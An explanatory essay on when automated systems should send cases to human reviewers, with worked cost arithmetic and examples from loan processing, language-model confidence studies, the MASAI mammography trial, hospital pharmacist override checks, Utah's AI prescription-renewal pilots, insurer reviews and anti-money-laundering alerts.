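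The EU requires banks to get a supervisor's permission before making a material change to a model they use to calculate capital. Riskier loans require more capital, so a bank can save money by adopting a model that makes its loans look safer. The requirement doesn't cover every lending model, but it can affect a loan scorecard because banks must also use their capital models' risk ratings when deciding whom to lend to.

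As originally adopted, the EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 treated a change to a credit model as material if it cut risk-weighted exposures by at least 15% for the loans the model covered or by at least 1.5% across the banking group. Risk-weighted exposures are the risk-adjusted loan total on which capital requirements depend. Suppose a new model lowers this total for personal loans from €10 billion to €9 billion, at a group with €50 billion overall. The 10% fall for personal loans is below the 15% threshold, but the group's total falls by 2%, so the change is material and the bank needs permission.

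These tests count only decreases. A model that predicts more defaults, like our bank's revised one, would normally raise the total and so pass both. The bank could still need permission if it had changed how the model ranks borrowers or defines a default, because the regulation also listed types of change that are material whatever their size. While it waited, the bank would have to keep calculating its capital with a model it knew was too optimistic, unless it added a safety margin.

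## How does a system decide which cases to send to a person?

A bank or hospital that has approved a model still has to decide which cases the model shouldn't handle alone. If employees checked every payslip the bank's language model reads, for example, the software would save little work. The bank therefore needs triggers, which are conditions for sending an application to an employee.

| Trigger | Example in the loan system |
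|---|---|
| Low confidence | The model gives a 55% chance that it has read the income correctly |
| Unfamiliar input | The payslip is in a format that was not in the test documents |
| Missing knowledge | No lending rule covers the applicant's type of income |
| Conflict between rule and model | The model's figure is far below the wages reaching the applicant's account |
| High stakes | The loan is much larger than usual |
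| Legal requirement | The law requires a person to take part in the decision |
| Request | The applicant asks for a person to look again |
| Random audit | The software picks the application by chance |

Kang and colleagues include several of these triggers in their proposed design. In one example, a payments system has a limit of $500,000 per transaction, and a request for $2.3 million to an unapproved country goes to a person no matter how confident the software is. In another, a learned model marks a payment as probable fraud, but the system lowers the fraud score because the payment fits the customer's usual pattern and breaks no rule. That could hide a new kind of fraud that the rules don't cover, so it would be safer to send such cases to a person.

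Low confidence is the easiest trigger to automate, but it misses confident errors. A model that mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one may report 98% confidence, because nothing about the payslip looks unusual. If the bank reviews only applications below 90%, nobody will check this one. Comparing the wage with the applicant's bank deposits could catch the mistake, because the deposits are separate evidence. The applicant could also catch it if the bank tells them what income it used.

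### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when:

**chance of error × chance that the reviewer corrects it × cost of the error > cost of the review + expected harm from wrong overrides**

Suppose an income error costs $2,000 on average, reviewers correct 70% of errors, and a review costs $20. Reviewers also wrongly change 2% of correct figures, which costs $500 each time. For an application with a 4% chance of error, the expected benefit of a review is 0.04 × 0.7 × $2,000, or $56. The expected cost is $20 plus 0.96 × 0.02 × $500, or $29.60, so the bank should review it. At a 1% chance of error, the expected benefit is only $14, so the bank should not review it. The break-even chance of error is about 2.1%.

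The threshold for review is lower when an error would cost more. If an error on a very large loan costs $20,000, review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 0.2%. The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers correct. If they corrected only 20%, it would rise to 7.3% for an ordinary loan, although the bank might do better to improve the reviewing.

The cost of an error should include harm to the applicant. A bank that counts only its own losses will underestimate the cost of a wrongful refusal and review too few refusals. The rule doesn't apply to reviews that the law requires, which the bank must carry out whether or not they are worth the expense.

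### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day, in five groups:

| Applications | Chance of error | Expected errors | Net gain from each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10 | $252 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | $111 |
| 150 | 4% | 6 | $26 |
| 200 | 2% | 4 | −$2 |
| 500 | 0.4% | 2 | −$24 |

The cost rule selects the first three groups, or 300 applications. If the bank has fewer reviewers, it should start with the applications that gain most from review:

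| Reviews a day | Lowest chance of error reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 18 | 14 |
| 150 | 10% | 14 | 18 |
| 50 | 20% | 7 | 25 |

Even with 300 reviews, 14 errors remain. Six are in applications that nobody reviewed, and reviewers missed the other eight. Cutting capacity from 300 to 150 costs the bank about $4,000 a day, and cutting it further to 50 costs another $11,100. The bank could therefore pay up to about $46 a review, instead of $20, and still break even on reviewing the third group.

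In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) also account for delay. In their model, the software sends a case to an expert when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the delay that the case adds to the queue. They assume that experts are always right, so their rule doesn't account for experts missing the software's errors or overriding its correct answers.

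In the loan example, if the queue is so long that each extra case adds $40 in delay costs, the break-even point rises from 2.1% to about 5%. The 4% group would then go through without review until the queue shortened. Identical applications could be treated differently on different days, so the bank should record the threshold used for each decision. It should also reserve some capacity for legally required reviews, requests and audits, or a backlog could displace them.

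### Why some audits should be random

The bank learns whether the software was right only when someone checks. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that overestimates its accuracy on one group of cases will stop sending them for review, so it never gets the evidence needed to correct the error. Their method assumes the worst case for each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases at that level.

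A random audit is a simpler safeguard. Suppose the bank checks 10 of the 500 lowest-risk applications each day. By the cost rule, these reviews lose about $240 a day. But after 100 days the bank will have checked 1,000 applications. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors will have found about 21 if the true error rate is 3%, instead of about three if it is 0.4%. They will also have wrongly changed about 20 correct figures, so a second person has to settle each disagreement before the bank can trust the count.

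### Calibration and the share of cases automated

The cost rule needs a realistic estimate of the chance of error in each case. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If a model is overconfident, the bank can often recalibrate it using past results.

Good calibration on average can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a diagnostic model reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 94% of the 900 with common conditions and 54% of the 100 with rare ones. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who trusts the score will be wrong about nearly half the patients with rare conditions.

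The bank also has to choose between automating more applications and having a lower error rate among them. In the loan example, automating 700 applications leaves six errors, or 0.9%. Automating 850 leaves 12, or 1.4%, and automating 950 leaves 22, or 2.3%. A bank that wanted an error rate below 0.5% could automate only the 500 safest.

Recalibration doesn't improve this trade-off if it keeps the cases in the same order. To improve it, the model would have to give wrong answers lower scores relative to correct ones.

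### Language models' stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 500 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o, an older model, answered 78.4% correctly but reported an average confidence of 90.9%.

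GPT-5 got 86 questions wrong, but only 17 of those answers had high confidence, meaning above 80%. Sending every answer without high confidence to a person would have caught the other 69 errors. GPT-4o got 108 wrong, 90 of them with high confidence, so the same cut-off would have caught only 18. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers would also have gone to review. There could have been many for GPT-5, because its average confidence was so close to the cut-off.

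In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option 19.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 38.2%. The questions were missing only a correct option, so the new option didn't describe the problem well, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the results as a serious failure to recognise missing information. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and only 18.6% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. A confidence cut-off would therefore have caught most of its errors, even though the model rarely declined to answer.

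Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence score, then asked them whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence scores predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

Kumaran also measured how often a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, the figure was 51% to 68% for the models' stated confidence and 62% to 80% for a score based on the probabilities they assigned to each possible answer. A hospital that can get these probabilities should test them as an alternative to stated confidence, but many suppliers don't provide them.

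Results on medical images are worse. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight downloadable models whether slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On scans from patients treated for brain tumours, no cut-off for any model kept errors to 5% of accepted answers. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could handle 24.4% of slices, and the others at most 2.5%. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, so these are best cases. Some of the errors may be debatable, because the correct answers came from outlines of abnormal tissue, not from a radiologist's reading of each slice. But four models retested on clearer cases still missed the 5% limit.

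Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported a tumour and when it reported one that wasn't there. How far a doctor could trust these reports therefore depended mostly on how common tumours were among the patients. If 700 of 1,000 slices showed a tumour, the model would report about 431 correctly and 89 wrongly, so 17% of its reports would be wrong. If only 100 showed a tumour, it would report about 62 correctly and 268 wrongly, so 81% would be wrong. A confidence cut-off that works in a specialist cancer clinic could fail badly in general practice, where fewer patients have tumours.

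A larger model may not solve the problem either. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found overconfidence across three families of image-reading models of various sizes and recommended recalibration as standard practice.

### How much local testing a cut-off needs

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested nine methods of estimating confidence on five models that answer questions about medical images. It used a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.8 with two of these methods. In 12 of the 28 combinations of method, model and question set where this cut-off accepted any answers, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

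A hospital can instead have experts label a sample of its own cases, and then choose a cut-off with a statistical safety margin. With about 1,000 labelled questions, mostly about radiology images, the three most accurate models could each handle roughly half of new questions with an error rate below 20%. That rate would be too high for most clinical decisions, and none of the methods could guarantee an error rate of 5%.

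A hospital could also use some of its labelled cases to train a better confidence estimator. With 1,000 labelled questions, using half for training raised the share that the five models together could handle from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500, one model handled 48.7% of questions when all 500 were used to set the cut-off, compared with 5.1% when some were used for training. A hospital with few labelled cases should probably start by using them to set the cut-off.

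These studies used multiple-choice questions, single images or benchmark questions, and most of the models were small or are now old. Newer models may give better confidence scores, but a hospital shouldn't assume so without testing them on its own patients.

### Learning to defer

A confidence score estimates only whether the software is right, and a person may do no better on low-scoring cases. A method called learning to defer trains a model to predict when a person will do better than the software.

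Suppose the loan software reads both handwritten and foreign-currency payslips correctly 85% of the time. Employees get 97% of the handwritten ones right but only 80% of the foreign-currency ones, because they make conversion mistakes. A confidence cut-off of 90% would send both kinds to employees, whereas learning to defer would send only the handwritten ones.

To train such a system, the bank needs past applications that both the software and an employee answered, along with the correct answers. It usually has employees' answers only for the applications it sent them. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research assumes one model and one person, and learns the rule from old data. A rule learned this way could become wrong when experienced staff leave.

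*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several people. In one experiment, the researchers used human labels for everyday images to create three experts, each reliable on only some kinds of image. Their method chose more accurate experts than a system that sent low-confidence images to a randomly chosen expert. The result shows that the method can find differences the researchers built in, but the experiment did not test whether hospital staff differ as clearly.

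People may also perform differently when they know the software has passed them a case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who were told that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without one. Records of how well people work alone may therefore make deferral look better than it is.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested routing on a large scale in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

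*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that in earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The rest had lower scores, so clearing women with lower scores without a radiologist would have been risky. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone.

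The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists were to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists could see every score, and the software could also mark suspicious areas on the image for scores of 8 to 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The supplier had set the scores so that about a tenth of women would score 10, but only 7.2% did. A hospital that uses a cut-off set for another population could similarly get more or fewer reviews than it planned.

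| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

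The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening stayed within that limit. The difference could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

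The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial hasn't yet shown whether fewer women die.

The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks and scores, which may have helped radiologists notice cancers. The reduction in readings came mainly from routing, but the extra cancers could have been detected largely because of the marks. All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the software.

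MASAI is good evidence for using a specialised risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram. It didn't test whether software can decide alone, or whether a language model can judge when it needs help. Transpara's developers trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 mammograms, and it did one task throughout the trial. The researchers also followed up women whose screening was clear, so they could count the cancers that radiologists had missed. A hospital that routes cases by a language model's stated confidence would need similar follow-up of the cases it doesn't send to a person.

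## Who reviews the clinical cases that are sent to a person?

The reviewer may be the patient's own doctor or someone who first sees the case weeks after the patient took the drug. How much a reviewer can help depends on when they see the case, what they know about the patient and whether they can stop the action.

| Reviewer | When | What they see | Can they stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Before ordering | The patient, the record and the alert | Yes |
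| Second clinician who co-signs | Before the order takes effect | The record and the proposed order | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Pharmacist who checks overrides | Hours or days after the order | The record and the prescriber's reason | No, but they can recommend a change |
| Remote physician who approves a batch | Before the prescriptions go out | Mainly what the software collected | Yes |
| Auditor who samples finished cases | Weeks later | The logged case | No, but they can report a fault in the system |

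The treating clinician usually knows the most about the patient but may have only seconds to consider an alert. Kang and colleagues' design requires a second clinician's signature for drugs such as digoxin, but this helps only if the second clinician judges the case separately. Suppose each clinician misses 30% of dangerous orders. Together they will miss only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30% if the second always agrees with the first.

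### Pharmacists who check overrides

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a doctor who overrides an alert for a very severe drug interaction has to type a reason and enter a password. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) counted 38,409 of these alerts over two years and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of them.

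A pharmacist checked new overrides every day except Sunday. If the combination still looked dangerous, the pharmacist wrote a recommendation in the patient's record, and phoned the doctor if the risk was potentially severe. After each check, the service muted that alert for that patient for 14 days. This helps explain why pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the almost 34,000 overrides.

| Drug combination | Overrides reviewed | Recommendations | Accepted |
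|---|---|---|---|
| A newer oral anticoagulant with another anticoagulant | 8,159 | 88 (1.1%) | 100% |
| Two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm | 3,959 | 146 (3.7%) | 76.2% |
| Certain statins with certain antibiotics | 477 | 60 (12.6%) | 63.5% |
| All combinations | 14,320 | 453 (3.2%) | 79.2% |

Doctors accepted about 359 recommendations, or one for every 40 overrides reviewed. Van De Sijpe and colleagues conclude that most overrides were justified. That seems right, although the lack of a pharmacist's recommendation doesn't prove that a patient was safe, and the study didn't measure harm.

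Anticoagulants, which reduce blood clotting, caused half the alerts. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days of each other, so it warned doctors who were switching a patient from one to the other. Most doctors correctly replied that the patient wasn't taking both. But in 88 of the overrides that pharmacists reviewed, the patient did have both prescriptions, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. A hospital that stopped checking these overrides because they were nearly always right would have missed those patients. A better fix is to make the rule check whether the two prescriptions overlap.

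At Lille University Medical Center in France, pharmacists see a separate set of alerts first and contact the doctor only if they think a change is needed. Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, found that pharmacists intervened after 38.2% of valid critical alerts and doctors accepted 71.2% of those interventions. The most common critical alert was for patients still receiving potassium when their level was already high.

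Lille's pharmacists reviewed about 71 critical alerts a month, and doctors accepted 19 changes. Leuven's reviewed about 600 overrides a month, and doctors accepted 15 changes. The hospitals and alerts differ, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the two arrangements. But Lille's rules could use laboratory results, while Leuven's interaction alerts didn't account for details such as the patient's ECG. Better rules would probably save a pharmacist more time than reviewing alerts faster.

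Both services also leave gaps. Lille's pharmacists are on call from 8:30 to 18:30 on weekdays, so a critical alert on Friday night waits until Monday. If a wrong dose could kill a patient overnight, the hospital needs a person who can stop the order before the patient gets the dose.

### Doctors who approve an AI's renewals

Utah lets companies test AI by suspending some state rules for a limited period. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions that a clinician had written. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks a national prescription database. It can renew a drug for up to 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

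The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally required physicians to review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reached a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. A patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any stage, and the software must refer cases that are complicated or contain conflicting information. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

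The state later required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total, before that group could move to the second stage. The state must also approve the move. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these changes and the removal of two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that also appears in several of Leuven's most frequent severe alerts.

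In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

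For every 1,000 requests, that means about 65 recommended renewals for which a physician wanted more information. In the second stage, those renewals would go out before a physician saw them, and in the third, most would go out without a physician ever seeing them. Many might be harmless, but the missing information makes it hard to know.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah reported in slides for its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because doctors don't always agree, but two doctors who see the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

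Laboratory results are a particular concern. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a JAMA Internal Medicine article whose authors found nothing in the public materials showing that Doctronic's software had access to these results or to doctors' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Under the agreement, the software asks patients whether they have had the necessary tests. Doctronic's drug list doesn't include digoxin, but it does include furosemide, which can lower potassium. A patient could truthfully report a recent blood test without knowing that it showed low potassium, and a remote physician who saw only that answer wouldn't know either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and the state's slides list improved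 record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That is roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600 renewals, but they may have reviewed more. Because the AI completed fewer than 600, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals by September, if completed renewals are the ones that count.

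Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that doesn't mean the physician reviewed it. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain conduct rules against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient, although the state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the state now requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI.

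### The acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI can prescribe a new treatment. Its app examines a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne, considers the patient's medical history and chooses among eight treatments applied to the skin. The drugs carry less risk than many on Doctronic's list, but the AI diagnoses the patient and starts treatment instead of continuing a clinician's earlier decision.

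HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage:

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| All reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients in the original agreement | Next 400 patients, weekly |
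| Sampled afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

The state's published answers describe two independent physicians approving each early acne prescription, while HealthDay mentions one. To leave the first stage, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI. The software must also have handled hundreds of cases without missing a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment. The first 100 patients may not provide enough cases, so this stage could last longer than HealthDay's figures suggest.

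Catching every hard stop may mean little if few patients have one. If five of the first 100 patients do, software that misses one such patient in five would still have a 33% chance of catching all five. Fictitious patients could test this much more thoroughly without putting anyone at risk. The state says outside organisations stress-test the pilots' safeguards and review their decisions.

### Can a sample reveal a rare error?

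If errors occur independently at a rate *p*, and reviewers recognise every error they see, the chance of finding at least one in *n* reviews is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

| Cases reviewed | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 | Error in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | Almost 100% | 71% | 12% |

Reviewing the acne pilot's first 100 patients would probably reveal a common error, but it would have a 90% chance of missing one that affects one patient in 1,000. After 100 reviews without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,250, it could be as high as about 0.24%.

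Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise 70% of them, the chance that 1,250 reviews reveal a one-in-1,000 error falls from 71% to 58%.

Monthly sampling can take a long time to find a rare dangerous prescription. Suppose a service writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them dangerous, and physicians check a random 10%. They have about a 10% chance each month of seeing the dangerous one, so on average they would take about ten months to find one. By then, about ten patients would have received a dangerous prescription. With a 5% sample, it would take about 20 months.

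A percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size for a small service. If the service writes 50 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is only five. The state should also set a minimum number, and physicians should check more of the cases involving drugs that can cause serious harm. They should still pick some cases at random.

### Should review loosen in stages?

In an April letter signed by eleven of its members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They argued that a prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, they said, patients could remain on unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that the board had heard about the pilot only after it began.

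The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the company had to demonstrate safety before review could loosen. They also said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists and that none was a doctor.

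The state's reply is a good defence of the first stage, but the board's main worry applies more to the later stages. In those, the physician will review a renewal only after the patient may have collected the drug, or won't review it at all.

Still, there is a reasonable case for loosening review. If a physician always has to approve every renewal, the service saves less time, and patients in places with few doctors may gain little. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so it is fair to compare the service with ordinary renewals, including those that arrive late or never. The early stages also produce evidence while a physician can still prevent harm. And a physician who has approved hundreds of correct renewals may start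 to check less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

The early stages measure agreement between physicians and the AI, which doesn't show whether patients stayed well. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and expected most outcome measures to come in later stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians had first approved all the renewals in that period.

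The software may also change after it has passed. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and using clinical outcomes to train the AI, so a record of 250 good renewals might come from an earlier version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. After a substantial update, reviewers should therefore go back to checking some or all renewals before they go out.

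Relaxing physician review in stages makes sense if it can also be tightened again. In Nolla's pilot, a severe adverse event or critical failure pauses automatic prescribing, and a physician again reviews every prescription. For drugs such as anticoagulants, the state should also require access to relevant laboratory results and evidence about patients' health before it relaxes review.

### Insurers' reviews of medical necessity

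An insurer's reviewer decides whether the insurer will pay for care, often without meeting the patient. Some reviews, called prior authorisation, happen before treatment, and a refusal can prevent or delay care. Others happen after treatment, and a refusal can leave the patient or provider with a bill.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. The doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all the cases. At five minutes a case, Cigna would have needed about 75 full-time doctors for the two months.

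Cigna disputed the report. It said the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they happened after treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had failed to give them the individual medical review they were due. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

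The UnitedHealth dispute concerns care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to override doctors' judgements and end payment too early. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the claims for breach of contract and good faith continue. Neither this ruling nor the 2025 Cigna ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

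The families also alleged a 90% error rate because patients won about nine in ten appeals. That figure can't establish the error rate for all refusals, because few patients appeal and those who do may have stronger cases. Independent doctors would need to review a random sample of all refusals, including ones nobody appealed, to estimate that rate.

A Senate subcommittee's staff report in October 2024 gave firmer evidence that refusals had risen. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't show whether an algorithm caused the increase or how many of the refusals were wrong.

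California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. State insurance law generally doesn't cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so many Californians lack this protection.

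Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has similar rules for Medicare Advantage, its privately run plans. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal based on medical necessity. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said plans could use an algorithm to help them decide, but couldn't end a patient's care after a hospital stay solely because the algorithm had predicted that this care would be shorter. The plan has to reassess the patient first.

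These rules require a qualified person to decide, but a signature alone doesn't show that the person considered the case. A regulator could ask insurers to log which records the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendation. A short review can be adequate, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's history.

In January 2026, Medicare began WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states for people in traditional Medicare. Companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Providers can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Software may help approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse it.

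The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a financial reason to refuse more requests, even if a clinician signs every refusal. Medicare should have a random sample of those refusals checked by clinicians who are not paid by the companies, and reduce a company's payment when these clinicians find that it wrongly refused care.

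## Who reviews flagged payments and referred loan applications?

A bank's monitoring software checks for signs of money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money, using rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag any personal account that sends $10,000 or more in transfers within five business days. If a customer who rarely sends more than $300 sends $14,000 to four strangers within that time, the software creates an alert. Employees then have to decide whether the bank must tell the government.

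A US bank files suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It must file one when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are designed to evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose.

### From alert to report

US bank regulators jointly publish a manual for their examiners, which includes FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. It leaves job titles and powers to each bank. A large bank might divide the work like this:

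| Person | What they may close | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | An alert with an ordinary explanation, such as a house purchase | The explanation and the evidence for it |
| Investigator | A case in which research removes the suspicion, if the bank's procedures allow it | Findings, and a recommendation on whether to file |
| Deciding officer or committee | Any case, by deciding not to file | The decision and the specific reason |
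| Filing staff | Nothing | The report, which the bank keeps with its supporting documents for five years |

The regulators have since relaxed their expectations about one of these records. In joint answers to banks' questions, also published by the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2025), they say a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file. That saves paperwork, but a bank that doesn't record its reasons will find it hard to check whether its staff are closing the right cases.

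The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one, or within 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. An alert alone doesn't start this period. If the software flags our customer on 1 June and the investigator finds the transfers suspicious on 20 June, the bank has until 20 July. The bank could therefore leave an alert in a queue for months without breaching the 30-day limit, although regulators expect a review within a reasonable time. In urgent cases, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately.

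If the activity continues, the bank can review it over the next 90 days and file again within 120 days of the first report. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators describe this timetable as optional. A bank may instead rely on its own procedures if they are reasonably designed to catch continuing activity.

The bank can't tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't explain that the four strangers are builders. A loan applicant who learns that the bank misread a payslip can correct the error, but with flagged payments the bank's own reviewers have to notice such mistakes.

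### How many alerts lead to reports?

Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.193 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, 7.66% more than in 2024, according to the FinCEN figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). All types of business together filed more than 4.105 million. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* (2026), a law firm's summary of FinCEN's annual review, gives 4.8 million for the 2025 fiscal year. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the totals probably differ in what they count as well as in the dates they cover.

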